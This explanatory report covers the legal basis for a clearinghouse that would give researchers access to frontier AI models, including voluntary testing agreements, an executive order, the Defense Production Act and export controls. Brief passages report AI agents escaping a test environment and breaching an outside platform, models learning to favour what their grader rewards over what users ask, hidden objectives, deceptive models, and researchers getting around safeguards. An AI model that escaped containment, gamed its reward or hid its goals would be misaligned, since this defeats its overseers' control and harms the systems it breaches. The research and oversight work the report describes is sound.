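# Legal foundations for a frontier model access clearinghouse: statutes, agreements and treaties

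## What is a frontier model access clearinghouse, and what legal powers would it need?

A frontier model access clearinghouse is a proposed intermediary between the companies that train frontier models, called developers, and outside researchers who want to study those models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The clearinghouse would receive researchers' requests, vet the applicants, obtain access to the models and set the terms of use.

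No enacted law creates a frontier model access clearinghouse as of December 2026. The closest U.S. laws are the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute. The "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in Executive Order 14409 handles software flaws, not requests to study models.

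### From request to publication

For example, a university team might ask for three months to modify an unreleased model, read its internal states, and then publish the results. The team would send the clearinghouse a research plan covering which model it wants, what it would do to the model, for how long, and what it hopes to publish. Staff would judge the plan and check the applicants' identity, funding, conflicts of interest and computer security. The clearinghouse would then agree with the developer on confidentiality terms and a means of access, most likely an interface through which the team can alter the model without holding a copy of it. During the three months, somebody would have to log the sessions, keep the same version of the model running, and cut off the team's credentials on the last day. Finally, the clearinghouse would check the draft paper for details that could help a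 thief or an attacker, let the developer point out factual errors, and release the rest.

Parts of this routine have already been proposed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists session logs, self-expiring credentials and agreed disclosure rules among the controls for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving companies a formal chance to correct an auditor's factual errors, but no say in the conclusions.

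### Why researchers want an intermediary

Developers run their own access programs, and some are generous. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs as of September 19, 2026, six of them run by frontier developers. The programs award credits, user seats or computing time, which mostly helps researchers use models that are already on sale. Nine stated who could apply, but six gave no duration and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda's own award of 25 seats stalled at the receiving university, where a request for clearance had produced only an automated ticket after 18 days. This is a single case, and the developer was not at fault, but it suggests that a clearinghouse would have to deal with universities as well as AI companies.

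The older complaint is about who gets access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances, while other applicants might get no reply. They also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. An artist whose tests exposed what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator lost his account repeatedly, without warning. Longpre and colleagues drew on their own circle and admit that the sample is skewed, but Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also describes companies as gatekeepers that favour research in line with their priorities. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall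 and Trager, 2023) reports that researchers said they had dropped whole research agendas because they had no suitable model.

Since September 2026 a few organisations have obtained much more access. That month, the heads of several frontier companies pledged to take in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with something like an employee's access. OpenAI signed up four assessors on November 16. One is Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records OpenAI's agreement that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Another, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,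 welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The selection matters more to the university team than the terms, because OpenAI picks its assessors and negotiates the scope with each of them, and a team with its own research question has no way to submit it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be selective about who gets access to their models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list leaked trade secrets, misuse of models with their safeguards off, and the staff time needed for supervision. They think technical and contractual safeguards can probably keep these problems manageable. They base this largely on practice in other industries, and nobody has yet tried those safeguards on frontier models at scale.

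### How deep access can go

The most limited form of access, which evaluators call black-box access, lets a researcher send prompts and read the answers. This is enough for much useful work. Longpre and colleagues cite many findings on released systems, including safety weaknesses that appear when people prompt a model in languages with little training text.

Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detectors to spot lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not. For kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training data, more access did not always help.

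With white-box access, a researcher can examine everything, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Goyal and colleagues point to an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team limited to prompting missed. Because the successful team had both, the weights alone may not explain its success.

Researchers can modify a model to see how it behaves under pressure to change. They have found that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training, a result Toh and Jain (2026) review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Charnock and colleagues put reading and retraining together in the highest of their three access levels. Hurel and colleagues separate them because a person who can alter the internals can plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. They rate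 this "write" access, which the university team is requesting, as the riskiest of all.

Access can extend beyond the model to the company that developed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines embedded assessment as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that as one kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favour what their automated grader rewards over what users ask for. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot observe this shift during training.

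How much an evaluator can learn also depends on time, computing power and the safeguards on the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits for unfair treatment of two groups, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model mattered more than access to the audited model's internals. In the mid-2026 discussion under the forum post *Model access for third parties*, one commenter reported that Apollo Research could not use a version of Anthropic's Fable model without its strict limits on AI research, while another noted that OpenAI had given the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such limits.

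### What the proposals leave out

The published designs for an intermediary are much stronger on organisation than on law. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) suggested that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing and data with academics, should also broker access to models. The paper expected that securing private companies' models would be the hard part, and proposed inviting developers, appealing to their reputations and perhaps paying them. It floated a mandate only for high-stakes models belonging to the government.

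Longpre and colleagues come closest to proposing a clearinghouse. They want developers to let universities, nonprofits or NAIRR approve researchers, much as the University of Michigan served as the trusted intermediary for academic work on Meta's user data. Each partner would admit its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse through its accounts. The companies would also promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US computer-crime and copyright law. All of this is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could pick a few compliant partners. The companies' promise also would not protect researchers from criminal liability, which only a government can waive.

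Other proposals would give a third party more authority, but not the power to make developers grant access. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access to company secrets, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government approves and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To influence developers, they rely on incentives such as insurance and government purchasing rules. Some bills in Congress would go further and license private verifiers, but a verifier examines a company on set questions and does not arrange access for other people's research. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body run tiers of access, but they say little about the legal basis. They compare the standards body to the one that publishes Internet protocols, which is an awkward model because nobody has to follow those protocols. Hurel and colleagues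 assume that a contract or memorandum governs access, and describe today's decisions as "ad hoc".

### Five powers

Identifying what could stop the university team at each stage makes the missing law easier to specify. Five legal powers would remove those obstacles.

1. To exist and spend money. The clearinghouse must be able to hire vetters, sign contracts and buy computing time. Without a budget it depends on gifts from the companies whose models it wants to open.
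2. To compel access, meaning that a developer must open the model by law and faces a penalty for refusing. Consent can produce real access, but the developer then sets its limits. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues list the terms: seven questions agreed beforehand, no queries to the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact non-public information.
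3. To keep secrets. The body has to protect trade secrets and security details from leaks, from requests under public-records laws and from rival developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
4. To share access onward. A government office may obtain a model for its own tests, as CAISI, the testing office in the US Commerce Department, does by agreement. It does not thereby gain the right to let a university in.
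5. To publish and sanction. Somebody must be able to release findings that a developer dislikes, and to punish both a developer that obstructs the work and a researcher who leaks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, but a letter cannot enforce that.

In the test case most steps draw on more than one of these.

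| Step | Powers it needs |
|---|---|
| Vet the team and its plan | Exist and spend; keep secrets, because the file holds personal and security details |
| Obtain the unreleased model for three months | Compel access, unless the developer agrees |
| Let the team alter the model and read its internals | Compel access at that depth; keep secrets; spend, for secure computing |
| Admit the team through a government body that already has access | Share onward; keep secrets |
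| Deal with a breach or an obstruction | Sanction |
| Release the paper | Publish; keep secrets, for the passages that must stay out |

The power to compel access draws the most attention, but lacking the power in the fourth row could stop the team just as surely. A state might be able to force a developer to open its model to officials but have no lawful way to let three academics join them.

### How much force each legal instrument has

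A statute, passed by a legislature, can supply all five powers because, within constitutional limits, it can create a body, fund it, bind private companies and set penalties. A regulation made by an agency also binds companies, but only as far as a statute allows. (The EU uses "regulation" differently, for a directly binding law such as the AI Act.) An executive order directs the president's agencies and lasts only until a president revokes it. It cannot put a new duty on a company without support from the Constitution or a statute. A memorandum of understanding records an intention to cooperate but, unlike an ordinary contract, normally creates no duty that a court will enforce. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually binds companies only through the domestic laws those states adopt.

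Legal arrangements that are faster to set up tend to have less force. A developer and a clearinghouse could sign a memorandum within weeks, and the university team might be at work by spring, but only on terms the developer accepted. An executive order could set up a small office inside an existing department almost as fast, but Congress would still have to fund it, and the developer could refuse to give access to the model unless a statute required it.

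## What can voluntary agreements achieve?

Voluntary agreements have already given government testers in the United States and Britain access to unreleased frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. No law required any of the five companies to sign, so these agreements are the best evidence available of what a clearinghouse could get by asking.

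### What the developers agreed to

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding. They set out how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, would receive each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for any public account of the testing. The trade site MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The three newer agreements cover evaluations before deployment "and other research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

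The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that developers frequently submit versions with reduced safety guardrails so that evaluators can probe for help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but that count doesn't show how thorough each one was. Neither The Next Web nor the Congressional Research Service mentions a minimum testing period or a right to read a model's internal states, which the university team would need.

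The Next Web reports that a company can withdraw at any time because the agreements are not contracts. The article does not quote any of the agreements, so the exact exit terms are uncertain. A company may not need to withdraw to avoid an awkward test. CAISI cannot subpoena a model or delay its release, so the company could stay in the program and submit the model too late for thorough testing.

The government's side of these agreements has been unstable too. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. By October the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).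 That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would go to work for the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could now influence the center's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money. Developers that signed agreements with a technical standards agency may end up dealing with the White House.

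Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on consent. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test new models, and no statute gives it power over companies. It has still gained access to some of the most sensitive models. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, the institute tested it and found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. But the institute's access can be brief. It had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

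CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The memorandum is between two public bodies, so it does not bind developers. It could still help a clearinghouse, because companies that want to sell to federal agencies have a commercial reason to cooperate with federal testers.

### The law behind the agreements

NIST needs no special statute to accept a model that a company offers. Its founding act lets it do research with industry and enter into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements. In 2020, Congress also told it to support voluntary standards and testing methods for AI. None of these functions lets NIST inspect a company that has not invited it.

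The most useful voluntary agreement for a clearinghouse is the cooperative research and development agreement, which 15 U.S.C. 3710a authorises. It lets a federal laboratory and one or more outside parties pool staff, equipment and intellectual property for a specified research project. The government may contribute people and computers but may not pay the outside parties. CAISI could therefore lend the university team a secure computing environment, but the team's salaries would have to come from a separate grant or from the university.

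The statute prohibits a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a participating company, with no time limit. The laboratory's director may, but need not, withhold results of the joint research for up to five years after their development, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as trade secrets had the company supplied them.

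In the test case, the model's weights would clearly belong to the company and stay secret. A finding that the model conceals certain behaviour after retraining is harder to classify. The developer might argue that the finding reveals how it trains its models, and ask to keep it confidential for the full five years. No frontier model has stayed at the frontier that long, so a paper held back until then would be of mostly historical interest. The team would have to settle its right to publish in the agreement, before starting work.

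The statute allows several outside parties to join one agreement, so CAISI, the developer and the university could all sign it. This would avoid the problem of onward sharing, since the developer would have accepted the university's involvement from the start. However, each project would need a new negotiation unless developers agreed on standard terms. A plain memorandum of understanding does not carry the statute's protections, so CAISI would have to rely on the general exemptions in public-records law.

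### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave voluntary testing a more formal structure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access and gave the agencies 60 days to design the system. Trump had abandoned an earlier draft with a 90-day access period, according to Tom's Hardware.

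The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of the designation. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that deceived its testers unless the model also exceeded the cyber threshold.

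A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, this period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which is earlier than the public release date that press reports often give. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could allow three days, or none, and still comply with the order.

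The access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves their content to a framework that the agencies design with developers. Under that framework, the government and the developer jointly select the trusted partners who get early access. The stated purposes are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

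The end of Section 3 bars anyone from reading it as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This rule governs only how that section of the order is interpreted. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the administration still placed export controls on two Anthropic models that same month. Under its general provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and its implementation depends on money that Congress has already provided.

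### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with company staff. *'Baffling'* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. It describes the text as a draft still under review, so it is unclear how final the August version was.

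Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only the participating companies would receive the framework's details. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not mention secrecy for the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

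Public reports since then have covered who runs the framework more than what is in it. Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the testing, although section 3 mentions NIST only as a body to consult. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News said that CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Nobody has said publicly how many models the NSA has designated or whether any developer has used the full 30 days.

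### The case for a voluntary route

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published four weeks before the order, makes the most developed argument for relying on consent. Ball and Frazier think the president probably cannot force developers to submit their models, because the emergency and defence statutes he might use are poorly suited to this. They also think he does not need to, because the leading companies already give CAISI models to test and could agree to do so two or three weeks before each general release.

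Under Ball and Frazier's plan, if CAISI concluded after a test that a model would expose public bodies, businesses or infrastructure to attack, it would tell CISA. CISA's director would then consider whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, which is the condition for using extra powers under the Homeland Security Act. If so, CISA could use the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help hospitals, towns and companies find and repair weaknesses before the model's release. Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a model that is strong at hacking would probably meet this condition, but a general rise in what attackers can do is not obviously a specific incident.

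Ball and Frazier argue that companies would agree to testing mostly because refusing could hurt them. They imagine a developer that releases a model that is good at hacking a few days before an election, without federal testing, and then takes the blame when the losers claim that somebody tampered with the result. A short test protects the company from such an accusation and weakens the case for a mandatory regime. In return, they say, the government must handle what it learns as carefully as it handles reports from private security researchers, or companies will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

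They have mostly been right about participation. Three more companies signed with CAISI on the day their article appeared, and a larger group came to the White House in August. An important difference from their proposal is that they wanted CAISI to reach its conclusions through "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations", while the order relies on a classified benchmark and the NSA instead.

The argument that developers have an incentive to accept government testing also applies less well to independent research. A brief federal test gives the developer cover if the model later causes harm. A three-month study by a university team requires more supervision, examines the model in more depth, and may lead to an embarrassing paper. A company could rationally welcome the test and still decline the study.

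### Secrecy, gaps and broken promises

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that only the companies under review would know the terms, and that the leaked parts seemed to miss many core safety concerns. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed test of hacking skill can serve as a guide to hacking, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But these reasons don't justify hiding who may apply for early access or what confidentiality terms they must accept.

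Test results have also become harder to see. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The center was still publishing on method in November. On November 24 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to its users' abilities ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the change when it wrote that month that the center no longer published its research. Britain's institute made its Mythos findings public under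 an equally voluntary arrangement, so the American pause is a policy choice and not a requirement of voluntary testing.

Coverage is patchy because companies choose whether to join. In June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta attended the August meeting and its chief executive signed a different pledge in September, but neither amounts to a testing agreement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find problems. The government's secrecy creates another gap, because a developer that was not invited to the August meeting has not seen the framework and may not know that its next model is above the threshold.

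Critics worry most that companies will withdraw, although none of the five is known to have done so. Gradual neglect of commitments may be more likely. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight promises they made to the White House in 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost points. Even so, outsiders could not have relied on the promises, because they had no way to check many of them.

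The newest pledge has the same weakness. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. Six weeks later, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

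Voluntary agreements hold best when companies expect something worse if they refuse. The Next Web argued in May that the administration's preference for light regulation made that threat weak. The June export controls strengthened it, but also made it less clear what "voluntary" means. A clearinghouse that depended on such pressure would gain or lose access whenever the White House changed its position, so its researchers could not count on access for even a three-month project.

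### Could the university team become a "trusted partner"?

Executive Order 14409 does not exclude universities from the trusted partners, but it gives no instructions for applying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for trusted partner status, so nobody can judge whether a given organisation is eligible.

The rest of the order suggests that its drafters had in mind partners who would use a model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Researchers appear once in section 3, as people with whom the government may share its benchmark assessments "as appropriate", which would give them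 test results but not access to the model.

A team studying how a model breaks into networks could fairly argue that its work strengthens cybersecurity. But the team in the test case wants to alter a model and read its internal states, so it would have to rely on a generous reading of "secure innovation". Even if the team got in, early access might not allow this work, since a hospital looking for flaws in its software only needs to send prompts. The order sets no time limit for partners, but a developer is unlikely to delay a product for three months so that academics can finish. The nondisclosure terms are not public, so the team also could not know in advance whether it could publish.

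The Federation of American Scientists proposes two fixes. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers to check the evaluation standards. These centers are independent laboratories that work mainly for the government. They do not depend on money from developers, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

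Published criteria would let the university team see what its application had to meet and why it had failed. The research centers might offer another route, since universities run two of the centers the federation names, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. But academics who took that route would be working on the Defense Department's questions and would probably need its clearance to publish.

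A three-way cooperative research agreement would suit this team's work better than partner status. It could specify the right to modify the model, the full three months and the terms of publication. CAISI could offer one under existing law, but the developer would still have to sign it.

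## Can governments compel access under laws they already have?

US agencies can already demand records from AI developers, and in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. But no statute clearly lets officials run an unreleased model against its developer's wishes, and none lets them simply bring a university team along. The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest, and it expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

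The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the government could not track and license frontier AI without new legislation. It ranks the existing powers that might help, with the DPA first, export controls second and emergency powers third. Licensing is easier than research access in one respect, because officials can issue a licence based on paperwork, while researchers need the model. Since the survey appeared, President Trump has revoked the executive order that was its main example of the DPA in use, and the Commerce Department has applied export controls to AI models, a step the survey had treated as a theoretical possibility.

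### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs, and has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". Section 705 lets the president obtain information and reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The power applies to any person, so a demand could go to a cloud company as well as a developer. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

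President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on this power, although it did not name the section. It directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The reports had to cover training, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce had begun to require reports by late January 2024, according to its announcement on social media. It had published no rule and few details when the survey appeared, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

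The order required developers to report the results of their own tests. It did not let officials run tests, so an agency could read that a company had found no deceptive behaviour but could not verify this. Critics still objected that the Defense Production Act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI finds both arguments "legally dubious" but concedes that the order was unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 of the act for one-off surveys of particular industries (the last one on AI was in 1994), whereas the order required continuous reporting in peacetime.

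The wording of section 705 may authorize more than the 2023 order required. A model's weights are presumably a company's property, and a government lawyer could argue that the only sensible way to inspect them is to run the model, since reading billions of numbers reveals very little. Congress strengthened this argument in 2003, when it confirmed that the power extends to studies of American industry's capabilities to support national defense. A developer would answer that inspecting property means looking at what is there, not running a three-month experiment on it. The developer could add that the section's procedures are designed for documents, since they let a company keep its records on its own premises if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what the records contain.

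The government's interpretation looks plausible for sending prompts to a model and perhaps for reading its internal states. It is much weaker for the university team's other request, to retrain the model, because retraining creates a new version and few people would call that an inspection.

Section 705 also requires that a demand serve the administration or enforcement of the DPA. Before making one, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer might therefore argue against compulsory tests on the grounds that CAISI's voluntary ones already give the government enough data.

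Title I of the Act lets the government require a company to accept a contract and fulfil it ahead of other orders. Because it covers services as well as goods, an agency might try to order access to a model. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government used this power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, which were already on the market. A developer could object that it doesn't sell anyone access to the internals of an unreleased model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical to national defense. That finding would be hard to justify for software, though less so for the computing power that runs it.

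Section 708 could help a clearinghouse without compelling anyone. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Competing developers could use it to agree on common terms for researchers.

All of this depends on a law that could soon expire. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then revived it and extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law moved that date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which is part of the law's text. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would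 extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August.

Under Section 705, the information power continues for two years after the Act lapses. However, the code's note on the section refers to the Act's general expiry clause, so a developer could dispute any demand made after the lapse. The president would still have an almost identical power under the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, but only for administering certain chapters of the law on the armed forces. Neither power would be a secure basis for a permanent clearinghouse.

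### The June 2026 export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to bar Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool against specific buyers who might contribute to weapons programs.

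On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

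The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

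The controls ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed. Access to Fable 5 began to return on July 1.

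OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview on June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos. It said the government had requested this and knew who the preview's trusted partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

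### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter depended on the novel claims that an AI model is an item under export law and that letting a foreigner use it over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

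The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The rule requires a release, and a person who sends prompts to Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its replies. The essay counters that the same rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. In addition, one of the provisions cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered all foreign persons.

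No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It claimed that the order went beyond the export control and emergency powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a future challenger would probably have to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

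These doubts mostly concern people who send prompts. The university team wants closer access to the technology than prompting gives, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to a model's weights probably is a release. If Commerce controlled the model, a team with one doctoral student from abroad might need a licence even though the developer had agreed to the project. Export law could therefore obstruct a clearinghouse. To avoid this, Commerce could grant an exemption like the June 26 one to a list of approved research teams and their foreign members.

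### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the events of June and July amount to licensing in practice, because the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Congress never authorised such a system. OpenAI may have agreed to the limited preview, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

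The article warns mainly that secret rules could be abused. It argues that a president could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. It also cites the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the government had designated a supply chain risk in February and March. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

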